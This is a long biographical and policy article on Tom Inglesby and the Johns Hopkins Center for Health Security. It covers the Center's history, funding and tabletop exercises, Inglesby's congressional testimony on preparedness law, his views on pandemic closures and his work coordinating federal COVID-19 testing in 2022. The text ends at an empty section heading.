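# Tom Inglesby: director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and government adviser

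## Running the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security

Thomas V. Inglesby is an American infectious-disease physician who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a policy institute in Baltimore. He graduated from Georgetown University in 1988 and from Columbia University's medical school in 1992, trained in internal medicine and infectious diseases at Johns Hopkins, and has worked at the Center since its founding in 1998. The Center lists his outside advisory posts in *Tom Inglesby, MD*. From 2010 to 2019 he chaired the board of outside scientists that advises the preparedness office of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and he sat on a group that examined laboratory safety at federal health agencies after a series of accidents. He now chairs a group that advises the World Health Organization (WHO) on issues involving both health and security. The National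 Academy of Medicine elected him in 2023. He worked in government for parts of 2021 and 2022, first at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and then at the White House, where he coordinated COVID-19 testing.

Health security means protecting populations from epidemics and other sudden health disasters, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. The Center is part of the university's Bloomberg School of Public Health and has no authority over how this is done. Its scholars study how governments and hospitals would cope with such disasters, write up their findings and try to persuade officials to act on them. In its *2018 Annual Report* (2018), the Center reported 34 active or pending projects and 210 interviews with outside experts. Its staff grew by 26 percent that year.

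The center's director decides what those scholars work on. Inglesby explained his reasoning in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018), *The careers and policies that can prevent global catastrophic biological risks*. He said no US agency had an explicit duty to prepare for extraordinarily large epidemics, because agency staff could barely keep up with daily problems. People outside government therefore had to make the case for that work and identify parts of it that someone could do. He cited nuclear winter as a precedent, since outsiders discussed it in the 1970s and 1980s until governments took it seriously. He thought natural epidemics, especially influenza, were still the more likely danger in any given year, but expected biotechnology to give less skilled people more power. Few people worked on deliberate misuse, he added, and even fewer on laboratory accidents that could start an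 epidemic.

Inglesby preferred to bring more people into the existing field rather than create a separate profession for the very worst cases. A catastrophic epidemic would fill the same hospitals as an ordinary one and require the same kinds of vaccines, medicines and diagnostic tests. The Center's subjects reflect this preference and include engineered viruses and pandemic influenza, as well as hurricanes, chemical spills and the aftermath of a nuclear detonation.

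Since 2012 the Center has run the Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Initiative, a part-time fellowship for people with careers elsewhere. It chose 25 fellows from more than 270 applicants for the 2026 class, the Center announced in *Center for Health Security accepts fellows* (2025). They came from employers such as the CDC, the UK Cabinet Office, the European Commission and the research institute RAND, and will attend three workshops of several days each. The program has more than 330 alumni. Because the Center can only advise, having former fellows inside ministries and agencies is probably as useful to it as the workshops themselves.

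The Center usually publishes its work as reports. In a February 2018 report, with Eric Toner as principal investigator, it concluded that American health care was reasonably ready for tornadoes and local outbreaks but poorly prepared for a severe pandemic, and it proposed a federal coordinator for catastrophic health events. The Center also presents its work to officials in person. In November 2018 it brought the CDC's director, Robert Redfield, to Capitol Hill to brief congressional staff on Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and it later set up a standing forum there, the Capitol Hill Steering Committee. Since 2023 it has also published on AI in biology.

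Scholars in the field also publish in the Center's peer-reviewed journal, which began in 2003 as *Biosecurity and Bioterrorism*, later became *Health Security*, and appears every two months. Inglesby is editor-in-chief, and Health Security's *Editorial Board* lists many of his staff as associate editors. This gives one institute considerable influence over what counts as sound work in a small field. WHO's *Dr Thomas V. Inglesby* credits him with starting the journal, but the Center's statement that he helped establish it is safer, since it was a group effort.

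### From Johns Hopkins to Pittsburgh and back

D. A. Henderson, the physician who had led WHO's eradication of smallpox, founded the Center in 1998 as the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense Strategies, with one year of funding from HHS. Henderson had learned in 1989 that the Soviet Union was running a biological weapons program in breach of its treaty obligations. By then routine smallpox vaccination had ended everywhere, so a growing share of the world's population had no immunity. Inglesby was on the founding team with Tara O'Toole, a physician and former assistant secretary of energy, and Monica Schoch-Spana, an anthropologist. In its first years the group held two national symposia and published guidance in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* on the diseases most likely to be used as weapons.

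After the anthrax letters of autumn 2001, Henderson left to run the new federal office for public health preparedness. O'Toole directed the Center from 2001, with Inglesby as her deputy.

In September 2003, UPMC, the University of Pittsburgh's hospital system, announced that the Center would join it on November 1 as the Center for Biosecurity of UPMC, with O'Toole as chief executive and Inglesby in charge of operations (UPMC, 2003). Henderson said the move would let the Center try out preparedness plans that until then existed only on paper, in a system of 20 hospitals and 37,000 employees. Russo reported in *Biodefense pioneers to start new Pittsburgh center* that UPMC's offer was also "lucrative" and that about 20 staff would move. The Center's headquarters stayed in Baltimore. UPMC credited its new recruits with a major role in raising federal spending on bioterrorism from $8 million in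 1998 to $4.5 billion in 2003. That claim should be discounted because the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters occurred during the same period.

Inglesby became director in November 2009, after O'Toole left to become an under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security. Brandolph (2009) still described him as deputy director and chief operating officer in *Newsmaker* on November 12. By the end of the month, the university's newspaper, the Pitt Chronicle, had reported his promotion in *Thomas V. Inglesby Named Director of UPMC Center for Biosecurity*. Inglesby named three priorities: the response to the H1N1 influenza pandemic then under way, the changing threat of biological weapons, and international partnerships.

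The Center became the UPMC Center for Health Security in 2013, a name that suited its wider range of subjects, and returned to Johns Hopkins in January 2017.

### Tabletop exercises

The Center is best known for its tabletop exercises, staged discussions in which participants play decision-makers in a fictional crisis. The organizers first write a scenario that specifies a pathogen, where it appears, how easily it spreads and what share of infected people it kills. They divide the story into episodes, each ending with a decision that real officials would face. People who have held comparable posts play the roles, receive briefings and mock news reports, and argue about what to do. The organizers then write up the disagreements and present them to people who can change policy. The Center has hosted or co-hosted four large exercises.

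| Exercise | Fictional threat | Players | Main lesson for the organizers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Winter, June 2001 | Covert smallpox attack on the United States | Former senior US officials | The country had far too little vaccine |
| Atlantic Storm, January 2005 | Smallpox attack across several countries | Senior political figures from Europe, Canada and the United States | No country could manage alone |
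| Clade X, May 2018 | Engineered virus, released on purpose | Current and former US officials | Federal policy left hard choices unsettled |
| Event 201, October 2019 | Natural coronavirus from pigs | Leaders from business, government and public health | Governments would need companies' help |

Clade X is the fullest example of the method. In the scenario, a fringe group that wanted fewer people on Earth made and released a human parainfluenza virus carrying genetic elements of Nipah virus. The Center deliberately gave the fictional virus only moderate contagiousness and lethality, but it still killed 150 million people, 15 million of them in the United States. Ten players acted out a series of National Security Council meetings before a live online audience. They had to decide whether to ban travel from affected countries, whether to quarantine the site of the first American outbreak, and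 who should get a new vaccine first. Jeffrey Smith, a former CIA general counsel who played the agency's director, complained that biosecurity was always "number 11 on anybody's list of the 10 most important items".

After the exercise, Center staff presented Clade X to audiences including the CDC, members of Congress and a meeting of experts on the Biological Weapons Convention. A month after the exercise, Representative Greg Walden cited the scenario's death toll at a hearing as a reason to renew the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (PAHPA), the main US preparedness law. Renewal was already on Congress's agenda because the law was due to expire that September, but the exercise gave Walden an argument for it.

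The influence of Dark Winter, which Inglesby helped design and write, is just as hard to isolate. In *Our History*, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security calls it "highly influential" in the government's decision to stockpile smallpox vaccine. Six congressional hearings followed the exercise, but HHS committed to a dose for every American only after the anthrax letters, and nobody knows what it would have done without them.

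The sharpest technical criticism of Dark Winter was that its smallpox spread too fast. Its designers assumed that each infected person would infect ten others. In December 2001 two British modelers, Raymond Gani and Steve Leach, used historical outbreaks to estimate a rate of 3.5 to 6 in populations with little immunity. A CDC team led by Martin Meltzer used three as its main assumption. If nobody intervenes, one case leads to 1,000 new cases in the third round of infection at a rate of ten, 125 at a rate of five and 27 at a rate of three. O'Toole, Michael Mair and Inglesby defended their figure in a 2002 article, arguing that few Americans still had immunity and that doctors who had never seen smallpox would recognize it late. Those are fair reasons to test a bad scenario, but they don't make ten the most likely number. The choice mattered for policy because the faster smallpox spreads,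 the weaker the argument for isolating patients and vaccinating only their contacts.

#### Event 201

The Center held Event 201 in New York on October 18, 2019, with the World Economic Forum and the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation. In the scenario, a new coronavirus passed from pigs to people on farms in Brazil and then spread around the world. No vaccine was available in the first year, and the scenario ended after 18 months with 65 million people dead. Participants discussed problems that governments cannot solve alone, such as keeping trade and travel going, moving medical supplies, paying for the economic damage and countering false information. The three hosts afterwards called for closer cooperation between governments and companies in each of these areas, and for larger international stocks of vaccines, medicines and diagnostic tests for health emergencies.

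Within weeks a real coronavirus was spreading from Wuhan, and people online claimed that the organizers had predicted the pandemic or even planned it. The Center replied in January 2020 that it had made no prediction, and that the figures behind its fictional virus did not match the new one. The details support this. Coronaviruses were an obvious choice for a scenario after the SARS epidemic of 2003 and the appearance of MERS in 2012. The fictional outbreak started on a different continent and in a different animal. The scenario was also wrong about the vaccine, which British and American regulators authorized in December 2020, and its death toll was several times too high. WHO later estimated about 15 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 together.

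Experienced players in an exercise of this kind will often find gaps in an afternoon, such as two agencies that each believe the other is in charge, or a plan that relies on a vaccine nobody has bought. The exercise cannot show how likely an epidemic is or how many people one would kill, because its authors choose those numbers at the start. The danger is that people will repeat the numbers more widely than the gaps, as happened when Walden quoted the 150 million and when people online seized on the 65 million.

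### Who pays for the Center

The Center relied on UPMC's support while it was part of UPMC. In the annual report of the Center for Biosecurity of UPMC (2011), Inglesby thanked the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a supporter since 2000, and UPMC's chief executive, Jeffrey Romoff, "who makes all of our work possible".

The main backer since then has been Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization now called Coefficient Giving. Its staff already knew Inglesby. *Tom Inglesby, M.D., Chief Executive Officer and Director* (2013), published by Coefficient Giving, records a conversation he had with the charity evaluator GiveWell while it was considering whether biosecurity deserved donors' money. Open Philanthropy gave $2,744,000 for the fellowship in October 2016. In January 2017 it gave $16 million over three years, which *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017) describes as Open Philanthropy's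 largest biosecurity grant up to then. In September 2019 it added $20,192,755 over three years for policy research, communications, advocacy and the fellowship, and in 2023 it gave another $10 million. The four grants total almost $49 million. The CDC also awarded the Center $23.5 million for epidemic preparedness in 2023.

Relying on one donor means the Center could lose much of its funding if the donor changed its mind, nearly $7 million a year at the 2019 rate. The donor's interests may also steer the research. In 2017, the year of the first large grant, the Center published a working paper defining "global catastrophic biological risks", the subject Open Philanthropy wanted studied. The timing is weak evidence of influence, since Henderson's group had been writing about catastrophic attacks from the beginning, and the funder may have picked people who already shared its concerns.

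Both worries have partial answers. The 2017 grant included general operating support, which leaves the choice of subjects largely to the director. The Center also named eleven other sponsors in 2018, among them WHO, the Gates Foundation and the Departments of Defense and State. But money for a specific project does not easily replace money that a director can spend freely, and federal grants create a separate problem because the Center's scholars assess the performance of agencies that help pay them.

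### Anita Cicero

For years Inglesby ran the Center with his deputy director, Anita Cicero, a lawyer. In *Anita Cicero, JD*, the Center lists her responsibilities as strategic planning, program development, budgeting and policy. She began as a trial attorney in the environmental enforcement section of the Department of Justice. She later became managing partner of the Washington office of Drinker, Biddle & Reath, where she was responsible for more than 300 lawyers and staff. There she also set up and managed consortia of pharmaceutical companies, some of which worked on medical countermeasures. Because of this work, she already knew Congress, the drug regulators and the industry when she joined the Center.

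Cicero also expanded the Center's work abroad, starting projects with India, Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, the Philippines, Indonesia and China, and working on Taiwan's preparedness for health emergencies. The Center's regular exchanges with Southeast Asia and India, which date from 2014 and 2016, are "Track II" dialogues, in which experts and officials meet unofficially and can discuss subjects that their governments might avoid in formal talks. The Southeast Asian series helped bring about a new institute, the Asia Centre for Health Security. The most concrete product of the work with China was the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a set of principles for scientists' codes of conduct. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, names Cicero as one of the project leads.

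Cicero's WHO work concerns dual-use research, which is done for a beneficial purpose but has results that could also be used to cause harm. According to the Center's biography, she chaired a WHO working group on that subject and another that drafted recommendations for governing advanced life science. WHO convened four such groups while preparing its global guidance on the responsible use of the life sciences, and Cicero was a rapporteur for the summary of consultations it published in May 2022. WHO chose Filippa Lentzos to chair the permanent advisory group that followed, as King's College London announced in *King's expert leads advisory group set up to enhance global health security* (2024).

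By July 2026 the Center listed Cicero as Senior Strategic Advisor. WHO's *Anita Cicero* page and the journal's editorial board page still list her as deputy director, and none of these pages dates the change or names a successor. Her duties may have changed less than her title, since the Center describes her part in planning and budgeting in the same words under both titles.

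## Advising Congress and the public on epidemics

Congressional committees invite outside experts to testify when writing or reviewing a law. An expert submits a written statement, summarizes it aloud in about five minutes and answers members' questions. The committee then publishes the statements and answers. Witnesses can offer proposals specific enough for committee staff to write into a bill.

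Officials listen as well. *Facing 21st Century Public Health Threats* (2019) is the transcript of a Senate health committee (HELP) hearing at which Inglesby testified in January 2018. Near the end, Senator Richard Burr remarked that a woman sitting at the back of the room had helped write the existing legislation. She now worked for the federal preparedness office, he said, and had "feverishly been writing notes".

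Inglesby has testified to Congress since at least April 2002. In Inglesby (2002), a statement on bioterrorism to the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee, he said the Center's mission was to influence policy and practice so that mass-casualty attacks would be less likely and less damaging. He therefore speaks to committees as an advocate of more preparedness as well as a physician. He usually tells them that his opinions are his own and may not be the university's.

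### The main hearings, 2018 to 2023

In January 2018 Inglesby told the Senate health committee that American hospitals had become good at handling small disasters. After the Boston Marathon bombing, 27 hospitals treated 264 injured people, and everyone who reached a hospital survived. But hospitals had no plan for treating many patients with a dangerous contagious disease, and most of the special units built after the 2014 Ebola epidemic could take only a couple of patients at a time. When Senator Richard Burr asked whether the country had learned its limits from Ebola and then done nothing to increase its capacity, Inglesby said that was probably true.

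Inglesby asked for more money for the two grant programs that pay for local preparedness. Yearly funding had fallen from $515 million to $250 million for the hospital program and from $940 million to $660 million for the health department program. He also wanted a national target of six months or less for developing a vaccine or medicine against a new epidemic disease, and $100 million to $200 million a year to help other countries detect outbreaks. The government had just resumed funding research on potential pandemic pathogens, microbes likely to spread widely among people and cause serious disease. Inglesby thought experiments to make such viruses more transmissible were not worth the risk. If the experiments went ahead, he said, agencies should publish which ones they approved and how they had weighed the dangers.

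When Senator Pat Roberts raised the defense of crops and livestock, Inglesby said he had no strong view on how the government should organize it. He told Senator Todd Young that he had not studied pandemic bonds, a form of insurance the World Bank had just introduced, well enough to judge them.

He testified to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee on November 20, 2019, alongside Tara O'Toole, his predecessor at the Center. His statement appears in the committee's *Biological Threats to United States National Security* (2020). He complained that the budget for the Defense Department's main biodefense program had fallen from $560 million in 2014 to a proposed $300 million for 2020. He asked for a large program to develop medical countermeasures against unknown diseases, and for plans to deal with epidemics too big for governments to control. He also wanted the government to restore a biological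 threat assessment that the Department of Homeland Security had stopped preparing. He said the assessment should cover foreign governments and apocalyptic groups as well as ordinary terrorists, but that nobody should make new pathogens in a laboratory to prove that an enemy could.

In that statement, Inglesby cited Clade X and Event 201 to show how a pandemic would disrupt travel, trade and troop deployments. He also cited the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, which was better evidence than a fictional scenario because countries had stopped travel and national economies had suffered.

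In March 2020, as COVID-19 was spreading in the United States, Inglesby appeared before the House Homeland Security Committee. In 2023 he testified twice to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, at a February hearing on how to investigate the origins of epidemics and a May hearing mainly on the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act. At the May hearing he also asked for better methods of tracing where a pathogen came from, and for plans to use them. He testified to the Senate on AI that November.

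### What he asked for and what became law

Inglesby testified to Congress before it passed the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (PAHPA) in 2006, and again before it passed the 2019 revision.

The original law followed Hurricane Katrina, when federal, state and local agencies had no clear division of medical work. The problem had already appeared on September 11, 2001, when some federal medical teams did not know where they were needed and waited at staging areas, according to *Never Forget. Always Prepare* (2026). That publication is from the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, the part of HHS that now runs much of this work.

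At a Senate roundtable on April 5, 2006, Inglesby asked Congress to put HHS in charge of the whole federal medical response (Senate HELP Committee, 2006). He also wanted HHS to take back the National Disaster Medical System, which sends medical teams to disasters, from the Department of Homeland Security. He said hospitals should have to join regional groups that would share staff, supplies and patients in a crisis, or lose their federal preparedness money.

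Seventeen years later, in *Preparing for and Responding to Future Public Health Security Threats*, Inglesby (2023) told the House what had happened to his requests. The table compares those requests with the laws.

| Request | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| HHS to lead the federal medical response (2006) | The 2006 law made the HHS secretary the lead official and created an assistant secretary for preparedness |
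| Disaster medical teams to return to HHS (2006) | The 2006 law moved them |
| Regional duties for some hospitals (2006 and 2018) | The 2019 law required guidelines for regional care and renewed grants for readiness |
| A standing emergency fund (2018) | The 2019 law let HHS use an existing fund before declaring an emergency |
| Threat assessments shared with intelligence agencies (by his account, before the 2019 law) | The 2019 law required the preparedness office to keep one current |

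This is Inglesby's own account, and a match between his advice and the bill does not prove that he influenced it. Before he spoke at the 2006 roundtable, Burr had noted that the White House's report on Katrina proposed giving HHS control. The department's assistant secretary for health had agreed with the report. The change would probably have reached the bill without the Center's help. Inglesby had wanted an under secretary in charge, a more senior post than the one Congress created.

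At the 2018 hearing, Steven Krug, a pediatrician, also asked for a similar emergency fund, and Senator Bill Cassidy said that he and Senator Brian Schatz had already introduced a bill for one. In January 2019, a coalition of 40 health organizations, including the American Hospital Association (AHA), urged the Senate to pass the revision, which included changes to the fund and money for regional hospital systems (AHA, 2019).

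The match on threat assessments is the weakest. Inglesby did not request them in his statement or answers at the January 2018 hearing, though he said in 2023 that he had recommended them in his testimony there. He did ask for a threat assessment in November 2019, five months after the revision became law, so he may have confused the two occasions.

The Center's technical work may have mattered more than its director's testimony, because it gave agencies analysis that a five-minute statement could not easily provide. By Inglesby's account, its staff interviewed drug developers before the 2006 law and found that a new medical countermeasure typically took a decade to develop. Many promising products failed in the late stages for lack of money. The Center then argued for the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the HHS office that now funds companies through those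 stages. Around the time of the 2013 revision, its scholars compared the national stockpile of emergency medicines with the threats it was supposed to cover, and briefed the CDC on their findings.

Congress has been more willing to authorize these programs than to pay for them. An authorization law creates a program and sets how much Congress may spend on it, but the money comes only through a separate appropriation. Inglesby proposed a fund of $500 million to $1 billion that would refill automatically, because Congress had taken more than 230 days to provide emergency money for the Zika epidemic. The 2019 law relaxed the rules for the existing fund, but by May 2023, after three years of COVID-19, Congress had still put no money into it.

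Project BioShield, a federal program that buys medical countermeasures, had the same difficulty. Brent MacGregor of the vaccine maker Seqirus told the 2018 hearing that Congress had authorized $2.8 billion for it from 2014 but appropriated about $1.5 billion. Burr said he and a colleague had written repeatedly to the appropriators, but their letters made no difference once presidents stopped requesting the full amount.

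In 2006 the Center estimated that an average hospital needed $1 million, including $400,000 for protective equipment, to be minimally ready for a pandemic like that of 1918. Preparing about 5,000 hospitals would cost $5 billion, plus $1 billion a year to keep them ready. The federal program was then paying about $500 million a year, and by 2018 it was paying half that. In the spring of 2020, hospitals ran short of masks and gowns.

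### Closures in 2006 and 2020

The lack of spare hospital capacity also matters for judging Inglesby's advice on closing schools and businesses, which changed between 2006 and 2020.

In late 2006 he published *Disease Mitigation Measures in the Control of Pandemic Influenza* in the Center's journal with Jennifer Nuzzo, O'Toole and D. A. Henderson. They assessed whether each measure a government might use to slow an influenza pandemic would work and what harm it might do. They favored asking sick people to stay at home and encouraging hand-washing. They rejected large-scale quarantine because it would shut healthy people in with infected ones and make it hard to deliver food and medicine. They thought it reasonable to close schools for a week or two. Longer closures would make sense only if shopping malls, restaurants and churches closed as well, which they expected to do serious social and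 economic damage. They concluded that communities cope best when an epidemic disrupts ordinary life as little as possible.

By late March 2020 most American schools were shut, and many states had closed restaurants and other gathering places. Some prominent people were calling for an end to these measures, arguing that they did more harm than the virus. On March 23 Inglesby publicly argued that the country should keep them for the time being. He said that lifting them would let the virus spread rapidly and overwhelm hospitals, and that the country needed time to obtain more tests, ventilators and protective equipment. Meanwhile, opponents of lockdowns, including Jeffrey Tucker of the American Institute for Economic Research, circulated the 2006 paper as a refutation of the policy Inglesby was defending.

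Part of the conflict is only apparent. The 2006 paper was about influenza, for which manufacturers could already make a vaccine within about six months and doctors had antiviral drugs. Neither existed for the new coronavirus in March 2020. The paper objected most strongly to confining groups of people by force, and Inglesby seems to have kept that view. In November 2019 he told the Armed Services subcommittee that police quarantines in West Africa during the Ebola epidemic "did not work". He also treated the closures of 2020 as temporary, co-writing guidance that the Center published that April to help governors reopen in phases.

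But he did change his position on long closures. States were closing schools and other gathering places together, which was the combination the 2006 paper had warned about, and its warning about social and economic damage applied to any virus. The best argument for the change is that hospitals had so few beds. In his 2006 testimony, Inglesby used a CDC model to show that a pandemic like that of 1918 would need 461 percent of a typical city's intensive-care beds at its peak. He wanted to prepare hospitals for that, but Congress had never paid for it. By March 2020, slowing the spread was the only quick way to keep the number of patients from exceeding the number of beds. That argument justifies closures of weeks or a few months better than closing schools for a year.

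### Preparedness policy since 2023

When Inglesby testified on PAHPA on May 11, 2023, he gave the House six priorities:

1. Make vaccines and medicines faster than the government did during COVID-19.
2. Prepare hospitals to respond without warning, with protective equipment, payment for treating pandemic patients, and data on which hospitals are filling up.
3. Have plentiful free diagnostic tests from the start of an epidemic.
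4. Let HHS agencies hire staff and sign contracts quickly.
5. Strengthen state and local health departments.
6. Prevent epidemics, through early warning, safer animal farming, controls on making the most dangerous viruses, codes of conduct for scientists and better attribution.

Most of the six repeat requests he had made in 2018 or earlier. The main addition is testing, which he had since coordinated from the White House. None of the six deals with closures or distancing, the most disputed part of the COVID-19 response.

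Outside hearings, the Center reaches Congress through the Capitol Hill Steering Committee on Pandemic Preparedness and Health Security, which it founded in 2020 with members of both chambers and former officials. Inglesby describes the committee as an educational forum, but members have also used it for advocacy. At one meeting, its members, who include former governors and senators, called for PAHPA to be renewed with improvements, as Citeline's *What Should Be Included In PAHPA's Reauthorization?* reported.

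Congress came close to renewing the law in 2023. The Senate health committee approved a bill by 17 votes to 3 that July, according to AHA's *Senate committee advances bill to reauthorize preparedness programs* (2023). The bill would have kept the hospital program at $385 million a year. Bio.News' *PAHPA legislation moves forward in Senate and House* reported that Democrats and Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee disagreed over how to handle drug shortages, and that the committee passed its version along party lines. Many of the law's provisions expired that September. Congress later extended several of them, but only until September 30, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2025).

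A second attempt to renew PAHPA failed in December 2024. Congressional leaders put the renewal into a year-end funding package, then removed it and many other provisions after members of President-elect Trump's transition team objected to the package's size. Murphy (2026) argues in *The Future of PAHPA and National Public Health Preparedness* that the long delay is partly due to PAHPA covering so many programs that other business keeps displacing it.

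Murphy also reports that Inglesby, speaking on a panel the Center hosted in early 2026, said the failure to renew PAHPA was creating uncertainty. A presidential order had shifted more responsibility for preparedness to the states, which may now have to keep their own supplies. Inglesby said protective equipment is expensive and hard to obtain in a crisis. In 2020, states bid against one another for the same masks. He also said states would have to balance what they store against what American factories can make. Stored respirators expire, and factories tend to close if they have no orders between epidemics.

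The White House has also lost people who could coordinate such decisions. Congress created the White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in December 2022, and Inglesby pointed out in May 2023 that it had received no funding. After departures in the summer of 2025, the White House had no senior official for pandemic preparedness or biodefense, according to Think Global Health's *White House Empties Office for U.S. Pandemic Policy*.

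Federal health agencies agree with Inglesby that they need far more money. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reported that in July 2026 the agencies proposed spending $53.3 billion on preparedness over three years, compared with $20 billion if funding stays flat. BARDA's share would be $33.2 billion instead of $5.3 billion. Prashant Yadav, an expert on the supply of medical countermeasures at the Council on Foreign Relations, objected that the budget contained no coherent plan of action. These figures are a request, and Congress has often appropriated less for preparedness than it authorized.

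Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Republican, introduced a new renewal bill on November 24, 2026. *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) says the bill would secure the main federal preparedness programs and strengthen the national stockpile. If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

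## Coordinating national COVID-19 testing

Inglesby worked on the federal response to COVID-19 for about fifteen months and coordinated testing only for the last few. In November 2020, The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2020) reported that he was on one of the teams reviewing federal agencies for President-elect Biden. According to the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health (2022), he worked with HHS from February 2021 and was a senior adviser in the secretary's office. He then moved to the White House COVID-19 Response Team, still on leave from the Center.

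The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and WHO both date Inglesby's White House service to 2021–2022. An NPR host said on January 10, 2022, that he had "just joined" the team (Yellowstone Public Radio, *White House adviser discusses U.S. coronavirus testing shortages*, 2022), so he probably started around the New Year. On January 12, the White House (2022) named him head of the federal testing program. Omicron, a new and very contagious variant, was then causing about 751,000 reported cases a day.

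He had left or was about to leave by May 13, judging by a podcast his university released that day, in which he discussed what he had learned in government. In June, Thomas Tsai, a surgeon, took over testing and treatment as a combined job, according to Health and Aging Policy Fellows' *Thomas Tsai, MD, MPH, selected as Senior Policy Advisory* (2022). Inglesby therefore ran testing for about four months.

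### The coordinator's job

Inglesby coordinated testing across several federal agencies but did not head any of them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized tests, the CDC advised people when to use them, the Defense Department signed purchase contracts with HHS, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) opened testing sites. Inglesby had to estimate how many tests people would want, make sure the government bought enough, keep manufacturers in business and get the tests to the public.

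Most of this work concerned rapid antigen tests, which people can use at home and read within minutes. The tests rarely give an uninfected person a positive result. Rader, Gertz and colleagues (2022) explain in *Use of At-Home COVID-19 Tests* that they miss some infections, though fewer when a person is ill and shedding a lot of virus. Laboratory tests miss fewer infections but take longer.

Demand for tests is hard to forecast because it follows the waves of the epidemic. A wave can pass in weeks, while a company may need months to hire staff and add factory lines, and it has little reason to do so when shops have stopped ordering. The government can promise in advance to buy tests, but taxpayers then take on the risk that no wave comes and the tests expire unused.

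The administration had made most of its big decisions on supply before Inglesby reached the White House. It used emergency powers over industry from February 2021, opened a faster route to FDA authorization that March, and committed $3 billion to advance purchases in the autumn. The number of home tests on the US market rose from 24 million in August to more than 300 million in December, according to the White House's *The Biden Administration to Begin Distributing At-Home, Rapid COVID-19 Tests to Americans* (2022). Biden also announced the purchase of 500 million tests for households before the holidays. Inglesby was not yet in charge, though he was at HHS for most of that year and may have argued for or against these steps.

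As coordinator, he oversaw the launch of the household program and the start of insurance coverage for home tests. He also planned for the period after Omicron, and at a White House (2022) briefing on February 16 he announced a formal request to manufacturers for ideas on how to handle unstable demand, fix supply problems and expand production quickly. He said their answers would guide new investments.

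### Four ways to get a test

From January 19, 2022, any household could order four free rapid tests at COVIDTests.gov, and the Postal Service delivered them. The 500 million tests were enough for four at each of the country's 125 million residential addresses. When NPR asked about Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, who had questioned testing people who did not feel sick, Inglesby pointed out that the program did not depend on state governments because the tests went straight to people's homes. People without internet access could order by telephone. But each address received four tests however many people lived there, and people with no address could not receive tests by mail.

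The administration was still working out the details that month. On January 11, Inglesby said in PBS NewsHour's *COVID hospitalizations reach record high* that the website would serve everyone at the same time, without priority. Three days later, the White House said it would prioritize orders from the most vulnerable households and the hardest-hit communities.

From January 15, private insurers had to pay for eight home tests per person per month. The rule covered 150 million Americans and helped those who tested often, but not those who could not find a test in a shop. Many people had to pay first and claim the money back. By mid-February, only 50 to 60 million of the 150 million had insurers that paid at the cash register. Medicare, the federal insurance program for people over 65, would not cover the tests until spring, after the worst of Omicron had passed. Medicaid, which insures people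 with low incomes, did cover them, though Inglesby said patients in some states might need a prescription. When a reporter asked him what the government was doing about high prices, he pointed to this coverage, which changes who pays for a test but does not lower its price.

Schools received an extra 5 million rapid tests and 5 million laboratory tests a month. Some used them for "test-to-stay", which lets exposed students stay in class if they keep testing negative. Schools had already received $10 billion for testing in 2021. At the January 12 briefing, a reporter asked why 10 million tests would keep schools open when that money had not. The extra tests were probably most useful to schools that already had staff and a routine for testing.

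The fourth channel was a network of more than 20,000 free testing sites, about half of them in pharmacies. Anyone could use the sites, with or without insurance. FEMA's new sites in New York and New Jersey gave over three-quarters of their tests to people of color. People who were too ill to travel or couldn't take time off work were harder to serve. The government had also set aside 50 million home tests for community and rural clinics, but by January 11 the clinics had ordered only about 9 million.

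### What 300 million tests a month meant

White House press secretary Jen Psaki said testing capacity had grown from 50 million a month in September to 300 million, as reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *White House selects Johns Hopkins epidemiologist as COVID-19 testing director*. She seems to have meant home tests on the market. Her starting figure looks slightly high, since the administration's count for October was 46 million.

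For a national survey, *Use of COVIDTests.gov At-Home Test Kits Among Adults*, Luisi, Sullivan and colleagues used estimates of about 129 million households and 252 million adults in the United States. By those estimates, 50 million tests a month came to one for every five adults, and 300 million came to 1.2 per adult, or 2.3 per household. A family of four testing once a week would use about 17 a month, more than seven times the 2.3 available per household.

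| Supply or use | Home tests per month |
|---|---|
| Supply in September 2021, by Psaki's figure | 50 million |
| Supply in December 2021 | 300 million |
| One test a week for 50 million public-school students | 217 million |
| One test a week for every adult | 1.1 billion |
| Eight tests a month for 150 million privately insured people | 1.2 billion |
| Two tests a week for every adult | 2.2 billion |

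Weekly testing in public schools alone would have taken more than two-thirds of the December supply of tests. The 10 million extra tests for schools were enough to test each student once every five months. Insurers had promised their customers four times as many tests as the country had.

The supply was much closer to what the CDC's recommendations required, which was testing after symptoms or exposure, or before seeing someone vulnerable. At the January rate of infection, 300 million tests a month came to about 13 for every reported case. That would have been enough for many patients and their contacts if the tests had been available where and when they were needed.

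The supply figures also do not measure how many tests people took. In *Remarks Prior to a Virtual Briefing on Federal COVID-19 Response Efforts*, Biden (2022) said the country would reach about 15 million tests a day in January. He appears to have added laboratory tests to the 375 million home tests expected on the market that month, which assumes people would use every home test. Rader and colleagues found that home testing peaked in January, when 11 percent of adults, or about 28 million people, reported using a home test in the previous 30 days. Their online survey undercounts tests because it recorded only one per person and left out children, but a large share of the supply must have been sitting unused in shops, warehouses and homes.

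Nobody could count home tests properly because most users had no simple way to report a result. Inglesby told NPR that the government was working on one but was "not there yet". As people switched to home tests, official case counts missed more infections, which made the next rise in demand harder to forecast.

### How the posted kits performed

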